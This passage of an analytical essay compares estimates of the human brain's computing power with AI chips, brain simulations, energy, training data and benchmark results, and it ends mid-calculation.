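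In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. An AI that designs a new drug still needs patients for a trial and a regulator's approval. In slides on the same theme, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, developing it into useful products and its spread through society, and stresses that a good model can be far from a useful product. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that this will hold forever, and say they don't know what comes after the world they describe.

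Intelligence can lead to power, though the two are different. The tools and knowledge that separate modern people from ancient ones came from human minds, and a machine might produce new tools and knowledge much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore also depends on their claim that outside limits will stay in place, which depends partly on people choosing to keep them.

### Machines that inherit culture

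Culture can't fully explain human control, because only some brains can use it. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee named Viki at home like a child, and after years of training she could say about four words. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026) offers one reason why culture takes hold in so few species. When individuals know too little, copying them isn't worth the effort, so social learning becomes reliable only above a certain level of individual ability. Some researchers give individual thinking an even larger role. They hold that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", which *Psychedelics, Sociality, and Human Evolution* describes as one where people succeed mainly by improvising solutions to new problems.

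Brains and culture probably both mattered, since each made the other more useful. This weakens the claim that greater brain power brings control by itself, but it gives little reassurance about AI, because AI systems learn from human culture and don't have to build their own from nothing. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.2 billion words in fifty years, so the training text equals about 5,000 such lifetimes of reading. The long gap between the first modern brains and the first farms is therefore weak evidence of how long machines would take.

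Machines could also pass on what they learn more reliably than people do. If a thousand copies of a program each try a different approach and the others copy the best one exactly, α in Henrich's formula is zero. Skill then improves in a population of any size, as long as the attempts vary enough for some to be better than the last. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, the blogger Meyer summarises an argument by James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas that every earlier leap in intelligence was social rather than individual. They mean this as a criticism of the idea of a single godlike machine, but a large population of AI systems that share what they learn would also be social in this sense.

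Text leaves out a lot of what people know, such as how a chemist's hands move or which supplier to trust. It also can't transfer property or other people's cooperation. Someone who inherits a farm gets the land, legal title to it and neighbours who respect the boundary, and reading about farming provides none of these. An AI system that has learned all of chemistry still needs people to give it a laboratory, sell it materials or follow its instructions. They may do so willingly if the system earns them money, and it would then gain control over the environment without force.

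## What an operations count leaves out: simulation, memory, energy and learning

Estimates of the brain's capacity, from Moravec's to Carlsmith's, are given in operations per second. One way to find out how much that measure leaves out is to simulate as many neurons as a brain has and see what the simulation does. Several teams have tried this.

### Networks as large as a brain

For years, supercomputers have been able to simulate networks approaching the human brain in number of neurons. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier simulations, including one on an IBM supercomputer in 2012 that had 65 billion very simple neurons and ran 388 times slower than real time.

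The table below compares four later projects. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai built the Digital Brain, and one at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou built CerebroSim. Researchers in Jülich, Germany, are preparing to simulate a network as large as the human cortex on the JUPITER supercomputer. Teams in Japan and at the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated the mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer.

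| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Time to simulate one second | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | 65 to 119 seconds | Signals like those in one man's brain scans |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 computers in the LineShine supercomputer | Not reported | Normal and epileptic patterns of spikes |
| Network for JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | JUPITER | Projection only | Projection only |
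| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 computers in Fugaku | 32 seconds | Activity of a resting cortex |

The Digital Brain comes closest to reproducing a particular person's brain. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, started from scans of their senior author's brain. Such scans can't show single neurons, but they show how much grey matter each block a few millimetres across contains and roughly how strongly the blocks connect. The team therefore gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter and connected them at random, with probabilities taken from the scans. They then adjusted the synapse strengths until the model's simulated blood-oxygen signals followed those measured by the scanner. With the subject at rest, the correlation was 0.93.

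That is a fit to the data, so it is weak evidence that the model works like the brain. The team also fitted a network of only 200 million neurons, and found that much larger networks built to the same statistics gave highly consistent signals. Using 430 times as many neurons therefore made little difference to the match with the scans. The extra neurons may do nothing useful in this model, or the scans may be too coarse to show what they do.

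In another experiment, one of the researchers rated how pleasant he found each of 30 pictures. The team worked out an input signal from the recorded activity of his visual cortex, fed it into the matching part of the model and let it spread. They then converted the model's activity into ratings with a formula fitted to his real brain activity. The predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.575 with his actual ones, so they accounted for about a third of the variation. Some information about his reactions did travel through the simulated brain, but the model never saw the pictures, recognised them or chose a rating.

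CerebroSim has twice as many synapses but does less with them. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, chose each synapse's strength at random and kept it fixed, because too little is known about how synapses change across the whole brain to model learning. As output, they show the spikes from 5,638 neurons in the region that handles touch. The spikes are steady in the normal version of the model and clustered in the epileptic version.

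The cortex-sized network on JUPITER is still a projection in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025). The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, and used 1,024 graphics chips of an Italian supercomputer. To estimate how large a network bigger machines could hold, they had four chips each build their share of a much larger network, without building the rest or simulating any spikes. Tangermann goes further than the paper in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, saying the team had already shown that the cortex-sized network could run on JUPITER. He also quotes Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, who says that even with simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain".

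The mouse cortex has far fewer neurons but much more detail in each. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes how it follows voltages and the flow of charged atoms within the branches of every cell, across 86 brain regions. The run sustained about 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, by the figure that Feng and colleagues cite. At 32 times slower than real time, this gives:

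7.3 × 10^15 × 32 ≈ 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s to run in real time

2.3 × 10^17 ÷ (9 × 10^6) ≈ 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP/s for each neuron

At the same rate, simulating 86 billion neurons would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, within a factor of five of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for models at this level of detail. But the mouse model can't learn, has no neuromodulators and receives only crude sensory input. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it, told GeekWire that running a simulation this large doesn't make it a full or correct account of the brain.

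Simulations have reached the scale of the human brain, at least with very simple neurons, but they have produced nothing like human behaviour. This is unsurprising, because their connections are mostly random, since nobody knows the real ones. Similarly, the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 language models performs exactly as many operations per word before training as afterwards, but before training its 405 billion parameters are random and it writes gibberish.

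For the same reason, they can't show whether 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, because a network with the wrong connections would fail at any speed.

### The worm with 302 neurons

Computing power isn't an obstacle to simulating the worm *C. elegans*. The worm has 302 neurons, and John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Even if it took as much computation per neuron as the mouse simulation, the whole worm would need about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a sixth of what the $999 graphics card supplies in 32-bit arithmetic. Volunteers and scientists in the OpenWorm project have worked on a digital worm since 2011. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the wiring now reproduce particular behaviours, but nobody has a complete working model of the animal.

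The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or, in many cases, whether it excites or inhibits the other. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated worm neurons one at a time and watched how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch.

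Knowing a brain's real wiring still helps a good deal. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fruit fly's brain from its actual wiring diagram, using more than 125,000 simulated neurons of the simplest kind. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons help start feeding. The model has less than a five-hundred-thousandth as many neurons as the Digital Brain, but it is more useful for predicting what an animal will do because its connections match those in a real fly.

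Nobody is close to having such a diagram for a human. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. The map would also leave many properties of the synapses unknown. Recordings of brain activity may not reveal them, since many different combinations of properties can produce the same recording, so researchers also have to intervene and see what changes.

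Some scientists hope to train a brain model on recordings instead of building it cell by cell. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists would collect over five years, and reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful.

### Storing the synapses

A real wiring diagram would also need somewhere to go. For each synapse, a computer has to store a strength, which takes 8 bits if Carlsmith's guess about precision is right, and the identity of the neuron on the other side. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. Together that is 45 bits, or about 6 bytes:

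10^14 synapses × 6 bytes = 600 terabytes

10^15 synapses × 6 bytes = 6,000 terabytes

Nvidia's H100, the chip Meta used to train Llama 3.1, performs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, twice the usual estimate for the brain. One chip would therefore be enough for the arithmetic, but each has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the synapses would take between 7,500 and 75,000 chips. Disks could store the same data cheaply, but they are far too slow for looking up scattered synapses every time a neuron fires.

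The large simulations get around this by not storing real connections. Each of the Digital Brain's chips had 16 gigabytes of memory, which determined how many neurons the team could put on it. Golosio and colleagues note that the model doesn't store information about individual synapses. CerebroSim can go further and regenerate a neuron's synapses from a random-number formula each time the neuron fires. Together with a more compact index, this cut memory use to 22% in a test on a small part of the brain. The method works because the connections are random and never change. In a network that had learned something, the synapse strengths would hold what it had learned, and a random-number formula could not regenerate them.

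### Moving the data

Memory also has to deliver data quickly enough. In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Amir Gholami and colleagues calculate how fast different parts of server hardware have improved over twenty years.

| | Growth every two years | Growth over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | 3 times | About 60,000 times |
| Rate of reading from memory | 1.6 times | About 100 times |
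| Speed of links between chips | 1.4 times | About 30 times |

Forecasts based on FLOP/s use the top row, but a brain simulation depends mostly on the other two. An H100 reads about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second from its memory. At 6 bytes per synapse, it can look up at most 5.6 × 10^11 synapses a second. If each arriving spike needs one FLOP, the chip uses about 0.03% of its arithmetic speed. Even at 100 FLOP per spike, the top of Carlsmith's range, it uses less than 3%. Nvidia's later B200 has more than twice the H100's arithmetic speed, memory and reading rate, in nearly the same proportions, so it would leave about the same share of its arithmetic speed unused.

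Real simulations have the same problem. Feng and colleagues sustained 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of their computers' combined peak of 2.2 × 10^18. Spikes are also hard to send efficiently between chips, because each is a tiny message that has to reach thousands of places. In CerebroSim the average message was 357 bytes, but the network works well only with packets of several thousand bytes. Sent one at a time, such messages would use about 4% of a link's capacity, so the team wrote software to bundle them. Lu and colleagues also found that memory and communication limited their simulation, rather than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues consider memory and communication the main hardware limits on simulating any mammal's brain.

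AI companies avoid much of the problem by serving many users at once. A chip can fetch a parameter from memory once and use it for hundreds of conversations before fetching the next. An H100 needs roughly 300 simultaneous conversations to keep its arithmetic units busy, and below that number, adding conversations slows it very little. Identical simulated brains could share synapses in the same way, but once they had learned different things, the chip would have to fetch each brain's synapses separately.

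Carlsmith deliberately set aside memory and connections. For a copy of the brain, that omission matters more than most of the disputes about his figure, but it matters less for a machine that only has to perform the same tasks. In 8-bit form, the parameters of the largest Llama 3.1 model take up 405 gigabytes and fit in a single server with eight chips. That is less than a thousandth of the storage calculated above, yet the model can recall facts from more subjects than any one person knows. We can use the number of synapses to calculate the storage needed for a copy of the brain, but we don't know how much of that storage the brain's abilities require.

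### Twenty watts

Here is the brain's power consumption beside that of AI hardware.

| | Power | Brains that could run on it |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 watts | 1 |
| One H100 chip | 700 watts | 35 |
| Server with eight H100s | Up to 10,200 watts | 510 |
| Large data centre | 100 million watts | 5 million |

If one H100 could do the work of one brain, the brain would be 35 times as energy-efficient. But the 7,500 chips needed to store 10^14 synapses would draw more than 5 million watts, enough to power 260,000 brains. The comparison depends heavily on whether the machine has to copy the brain or only match its work.

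Moving data accounts for much of the difference in energy use between computers and brains. The engineer Mark Horowitz estimated in 2014 that fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes several hundred times as much energy as adding it to another number. The brain stores the strength of a synapse in the synapse itself, so it doesn't have to fetch it from elsewhere. Brain cells also use less energy when they aren't firing, which is most of the time for most of them.

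Comparing power alone doesn't show whether the brain or the machine uses less energy for a given job, because the machine may finish sooner. If a person takes an hour to write a page, the brain alone uses 20 watt-hours. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a typical question to ChatGPT, with an answer of about that length, used 0.3 watt-hours, which makes the machine more than sixty times as efficient. A model that works through a problem at length before answering uses more. If it generated fifty times as much text to produce the page, it would use about 15 watt-hours, not far below the brain's 20.

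We should also count the energy that goes into learning. Meta reports that training the largest Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million hours of H100 time. At 700 watts, that is about 21,600 megawatt-hours, before cooling and other equipment. A brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours by the age of twenty, so the training took as much energy as 6,200 brains use in growing up. But Meta only has to train the model once. If copies of it did the work of more than 6,200 people, the energy spent on learning would be lower per worker than for humans. (Feeding the rest of the body takes about four times as much energy as the brain, which improves the machine's position further.)

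### Words in childhood

People learn language from far less text than machines do. In a study published in 2017 by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues, small recorders that American children wore at home picked up about 12,000 words of adult speech a day. At that rate, a child would hear about 50 million words by the age of twelve, or 100 million if we allow generously for talkative families. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 11 trillion words, about 110,000 times as many, and Alibaba used more than twice as much text as Meta for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

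One objection is that children learn from much more than words. LeCun points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second, then by that age the child has received:

16,000 × 3,600 × (2 × 10^6) ≈ 10^14 bytes

Llama's training text comes to about 6 × 10^13 bytes, so on this count the child has had more data. But most of what the eyes send is repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk, usually without much delay, so sight can't explain most of the gap.

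Children also begin with a brain shaped by evolution, whereas a language model usually begins with random parameters. Part of the model's training may therefore correspond to evolution rather than childhood. Allowing for this makes the comparison fairer, but doesn't reduce the data needed to train a model.

Language models can learn from less text than they usually get. In the BabyLM Challenge, a contest held since 2023, researchers train language models on no more than 100 million words. In the first year, the winning models scored higher on the contest's tests, which were mainly of grammar and understanding sentences, than some models trained on trillions of words. Large models may therefore need much of their extra text to learn facts and skills that no child has, such as knowledge of tax law in many countries.

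Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested that brains and language models solve opposite problems. A brain has a huge number of connections but little experience to adjust them with. On the figures above, a child hears about one word for every million synapses, while the largest Llama 3.1 was trained on about 27 words for every parameter. The training method used for artificial networks is clearly worse than the brain's at learning from a few examples, but Hinton concludes that it may be better at packing knowledge into few connections.

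People also keep learning while they work. Someone who hears a new colleague's name can remember it for years without a separate period of training. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed once it is in use. It can use new information in the text it is given, and it can keep notes, but changing its parameters takes further training. An operations count doesn't measure the ability to learn while working, which matters a great deal in any job where the worker has to improve over months.

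### Ten bits a second

The brain looks slow when we measure the information in behaviour instead of counting operations. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.

A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Experiments by the mathematician Claude Shannon indicated in 1951 that English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded have to memorise it first. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, so its starting position contains 65 bits. A champion can memorise it in about five and a half seconds, a rate of about 12 bits a second. Zheng and Meister get similar figures for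 speech, memory contests and video games.

The senses take in roughly a billion bits a second, about a hundred million times more than goes out. Zheng and Meister consider this gap unexplained, since the brain has billions of neurons and a single one can transmit about 10 bits a second. They also doubt that a brain implant would let healthy people communicate much faster, because thinking, rather than the fingers or the voice, seems to limit the speed.

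Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 that Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits a second leaves out most of what the brain does to control the body. A typist also keeps her balance, holds up her head and adjusts dozens of muscles to every small disturbance. Including the information in these adjustments would raise the total well above 10 bits a second. The estimate is better understood as the speed of deliberate choice. General Electric's contestants, who took minutes to multiply two numbers, faced this kind of limit.

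The figure also doesn't measure how much computation the choices take. Deep Blue spent around three minutes on a move and examined some 36 billion positions in that time. A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves, so the choice of one carries about 5 bits. Deep Blue's output was therefore only about 0.03 bits a second, despite the size of its search.

A person's output also doesn't reveal everything in their brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent one. A diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain.

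At 10 bits a second, a person would take in or express about 3 × 10^10 bits, or 4 gigabytes, in a hundred years, a tiny fraction of what the synapses could hold. A language model that writes 50 words a second produces about 250 bits a second by the same measure, 25 times the human rate. This makes it hard for a person to check everything such a model writes, whatever the brain's capacity in FLOP/s.

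### Which measures favour the brain

The machine in this table is an H100 chip or a language model of the kind described above, whichever fits the measure.

| Measure | Brain | Machine | Better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | About 10^15 FLOP/s, with a range from 10^13 to 10^17 | 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for one chip | Unclear |
| Memory beside the processor | 600 to 6,000 terabytes to store it on a computer | 80 gigabytes for one chip | Brain |
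| Power | 20 watts | 700 watts for one chip | Brain |
| Energy to write a page | 20 watt-hours | 0.3 watt-hours, or about 15 with long reasoning | Machine |
| Energy to learn | 3.5 megawatt-hours by age twenty | 21,600 megawatt-hours, shared by all copies | Brain for one worker, machine for many thousands |
| Words needed to learn a language well | Under 100 million | 11 trillion in Llama 3.1's training, though far fewer suffice for grammar | Brain |
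| Learning while at work | Continual | Limited while parameters stay fixed | Brain |
| Speed of deliberate output | About 10 bits a second | About 250 bits a second | Machine |
| Passing on what it has learned | Slow and incomplete | Exact copies | Machine |

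## What followed when computers passed the estimates

Measured by arithmetic speed alone, computers have passed almost every serious estimate of what a brain needs. If matching the brain's computing capacity quickly led to matching its abilities, human-level machines should have appeared soon afterwards. Whether they did depends partly on whether we count from when supercomputers passed the estimates or from when single chips did. Supercomputers passed Moravec's and Carlsmith's figures more than a decade earlier than single chips.

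### When the hardware crossed each level

| FLOP/s | Why the level matters | One Nvidia chip | One supercomputer or data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Moravec's estimate, counting an instruction as a FLOP | V100, 2017 (16-bit) | BlueGene/L, 2005 (64-bit) |
| 10^15 | More likely than not enough, according to Carlsmith | H100, 2022 (8-bit) | Roadrunner, 2008 (64-bit) |
| 10^17 | Top of the range Carlsmith finds plausible | None | Summit, 2018 (64-bit) |
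| 10^20 | A tenth of the level Carlsmith thought unlikely to be needed | None | Colossus 1, September 2024 (16-bit) |
| 10^21 | The level Carlsmith thought unlikely to be needed | None | New Carlisle, March 2026 (8-bit) |

The 64-bit figures are speeds that supercomputers reached on a standard test, and the others are peak speeds on paper. Precision changes some of the dates. The H100 performs 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, rates the same chip at about 15,800 on a scale that multiplies trillions of operations a second by their length in bits. Dividing by 16 gives 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, just short of 10^15. (Cerebras, which makes a processor out of a whole silicon wafer, advertises more than 10^17 for it.)

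The figures for the two largest levels come from Epoch AI, which expresses the capacity of data centres as a number of H100 chips. Colossus 1, built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024. Supplying 10^21 FLOP/s takes about 505,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic and about a million in 16-bit arithmetic. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana had the equivalent of 690,000 by March 2026, and Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would pass a million in July.

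If Carlsmith is right about 10^21, New Carlisle very probably has enough processing power to match one person. Its chips would also hold about 55,000 terabytes, at 80 gigabytes per H100, which is nine times the higher estimate of the memory needed to store a brain's synapses. The links between the chips may still be too slow to copy a brain, but a lack of processing power is no longer a likely reason that nobody has matched one.

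Not much happened in AI when the fastest supercomputers passed 10^15 FLOP/s. In 2007 Microsoft introduced Asirra, a security test that asked people to pick out the cats from photographs of cats and dogs, a task computers did badly. In 2008, the year Roadrunner set its record, the researcher Philippe Golle built a program that classified about 83% of the photographs correctly. Progress in AI looks far more impressive around the time a single chip passed the same mark. Nvidia announced that chip, the H100, in March 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 in March 2023.

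### Training runs longer than a lifetime

Training compute has also passed 10^24 FLOP, Cotra's lifetime anchor before she adjusted it.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Human lifetimes at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | 40 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

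Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4, whose developers haven't published the totals. It lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but newer models may have used more computation.

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain gives a lifetime total between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4's training compute exceeds even the top of that range, so uncertainty about the brain hardly affects the comparison.

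Cotra's adjusted median for the lifetime anchor was 10^28 FLOP, twenty times as much as Grok 4 used. But she counted in FLOP at the efficiency of 2020, and algorithms have improved since. At the threefold annual gain in the data that Alexander relied on:

5 × 10^26 × 3^5 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, counted as if algorithms had stayed as they were in 2020

By this count, training passed her lifetime median by 2025 without producing transformative AI. This is some evidence against the lifetime anchor but doesn't refute it, because 10^28 was the middle of a wide range. The same total is about a thousandth of the median for short-horizon training, so it provides little evidence about the anchors to which she gave most of the weight.

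A final training run is also only part of what it takes to create a model. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final runs, according to a note in its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A child's brain doesn't have to run the equivalent experiments, because they already happened during evolution.

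### The cost of running a current model

Once somebody has trained a language model, running it takes surprisingly little arithmetic. The model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, it performs about one multiplication and one addition with every parameter it uses. Many recent models divide their parameters into groups and use only some of them for each token, so the calculation needs the number of active parameters:

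FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

Mistral Large 4, an open model that anyone can download, has 49 billion active parameters. At 50 tokens a second, which is far faster than anyone talks, it needs:

2 × (4.9 × 10^10) × 50 ≈ 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s

That is half a percent of 10^15 and below 10^13, the bottom of Carlsmith's range. In a very long conversation, referring back to earlier text takes more computation, but even a tenfold increase would bring the total to only a twentieth of 10^15. The largest Llama 3.1 model uses all of its 405 billion parameters for each token and needs only about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s at the same speed.

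Long reasoning doesn't close the gap either. If Mistral Large 4 writes a million tokens of notes before answering, it performs about 10^17 FLOP, which a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in 100 seconds. At that rate, an hour of a person's work takes as much computation as the model would use to write about 37 million tokens, enough to fill some 300 novels.

So such models can do some tasks well with less than 10^15 FLOP/s, including translation, answering exam questions and writing routine code. This is compatible with Carlsmith's claim, but harder to reconcile with the idea that a machine must reach the brain's speed before it can do intellectual work.

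While someone writes an email, the brain also runs the body and forms lasting memories, which the model doesn't do. The example therefore can't show that 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s is enough for everything a person does. It also doesn't prove that the estimates of the brain are too high, because the brain may use most of its capacity for those other tasks. And companies don't publish the size of their best models, which may need considerably more computing power than an open one.

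### All the chips and all the people

Eight billion brains at 10^15 FLOP/s perform 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that perhaps 16 million of those were running. In 8-bit arithmetic, everything sold comes to:

(2 × 10^7) × (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s

At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the world's AI chips have the computing capacity of about 40 million brains, which is roughly the population of Canada and half a percent of humanity's total. OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, or 3.4 million brains. Under Carlsmith's range of estimates, the world's AI chips match anywhere from 400,000 to four billion brains.

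Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only chips from the largest designers of dedicated AI chips, does not subtract retired chips, and includes chips delivered but not yet switched on. It also leaves out phones, home computers and gaming cards, so the world's computers as a whole are closer to matching humanity than these figures suggest.

In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson found that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, it would match eight billion brains in mid-2030. Growth may be slowing, though. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that 8-bit capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 between mid-2025 and mid-2026. If that rate held, the date would be about a year later.

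Counting copies of a model gives a completely different picture. If the chips sold by the end of 2025 did nothing but run Mistral Large 4, and kept every arithmetic unit busy, they could run:

(4 × 10^22) ÷ (5 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^9 copies

That is one writer for every person alive, each producing 50 tokens a second. The true number would be much smaller, because companies use many of the chips for research and training, and chips running a model spend much of their time waiting for memory. Still, the same hardware is equivalent to 40 million people by their estimated FLOP/s, but to as many as eight billion writers by the amount of text a model can produce. Shiller concludes that compute is unlikely to be a hard limit on how many AI systems people come to regard as minds, and that interest and comfort will matter more.

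FLOP/s can also understate how fast the capacity to run models is growing. Li estimated how many requests from AI agents the world's chips could serve, where an agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and keeps a long record of what it has done. This capacity grew 4.6 times in the year that 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times, because newer chips have more memory, read it faster and exchange data more quickly. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can serve eight times as many of these requests as an H200, a much larger advantage than it has in arithmetic. These figures are calculated, and in a test with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 managed about half of what the calculation predicted.

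### What the systems can do

METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that AI systems complete half the time, give the longest record of what these systems can do.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

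From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew about 200-fold in three years. The GPT-5 value comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and a correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Estimates of the longest horizons are much less certain. METR first announced 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 6 to 98 hours. The range was so wide because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, which are mostly in software and have clear right answers.

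Other tests have also stopped being difficult for AI systems. ARC-AGI-3, from a foundation that Chollet co-founded, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% the same day when run with different software, which included OpenAI's own methods for managing long records. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare GPT-6 Astra with other models, and does not claim that the model has general human-level intelligence.

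Scores also rose quickly on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because Epoch AI had found errors in many of the problems and replaced the original 50 with a corrected set of 43.

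Forecasters also picked tasks in advance, and Kurzweil's was the Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once, and the judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has a bet on his prediction that requires two-hour interviews, which is a much harder test. One of Carlsmith's examples was reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature*. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4's comments on papers from the *Nature* journals with those of human reviewers. Even with a time horizon of under four minutes, GPT-4 shared about 31% of its points with a given reviewer, while two human reviewers shared about 29% with each other. Making the same points as a reviewer isn't the same as judging a paper well, though.

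AI systems are less reliable than these results suggest. When METR first measured GPT-5, on an older set of tasks, its horizon was over two hours at a 50% success rate but only about 25 minutes at 80%. Someone who needs a job done properly nearly every time can therefore trust a system only with much shorter tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", but *Help Net Security* reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results.

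Physical work is further behind. Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that computers could more easily match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, simulated robots attempted 50 household chores, and the winning entry scored 26% even with credit for partly finished jobs. Robots may have improved since, but none can yet be left to run an ordinary household. The best systems, by contrast, do better than nearly all people on FrontierMath. Machines have therefore reached functional parity on many tasks done at a computer but still fall short on a lot of physical work.

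### Why ability arrived when it did

Roadrunner had enough arithmetic speed in 2008 to run 200 copies of Mistral Large 4, and about 100 terabytes of memory to hold the parameters, but the model did not yet exist. Moravec's supporters could say that the hardware threshold was real and the software was late. They would be right about the software, but a model that needs only half a percent of Roadrunner's speed is poor evidence for a threshold at 10^15 FLOP/s. The Earth Simulator, a Japanese machine from 2002, could have run several copies, so by this measure the hardware was sufficient even earlier.

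Calling the missing ingredient "software" also hides what it takes to make it. If Roadrunner had run at full speed on nothing else, training GPT-4 would have taken:

(2 × 10^25) ÷ 10^15 = 2 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 630 years

Three more years of algorithmic progress, at a threefold gain each year, would cut this to about 23 years. So even with the methods of 2025, the world's fastest computer in 2008 could not have trained GPT-4 in a reasonable time. Colossus 1, running at 40% of its peak speed, could have trained it in six days.

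This is the best evidence that training compute mattered more than running compute. It also explains why capable models appeared at about the same time as chips that match the brain. Suppose a company buys 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP/s and runs them for 100 days at 40% of their peak:

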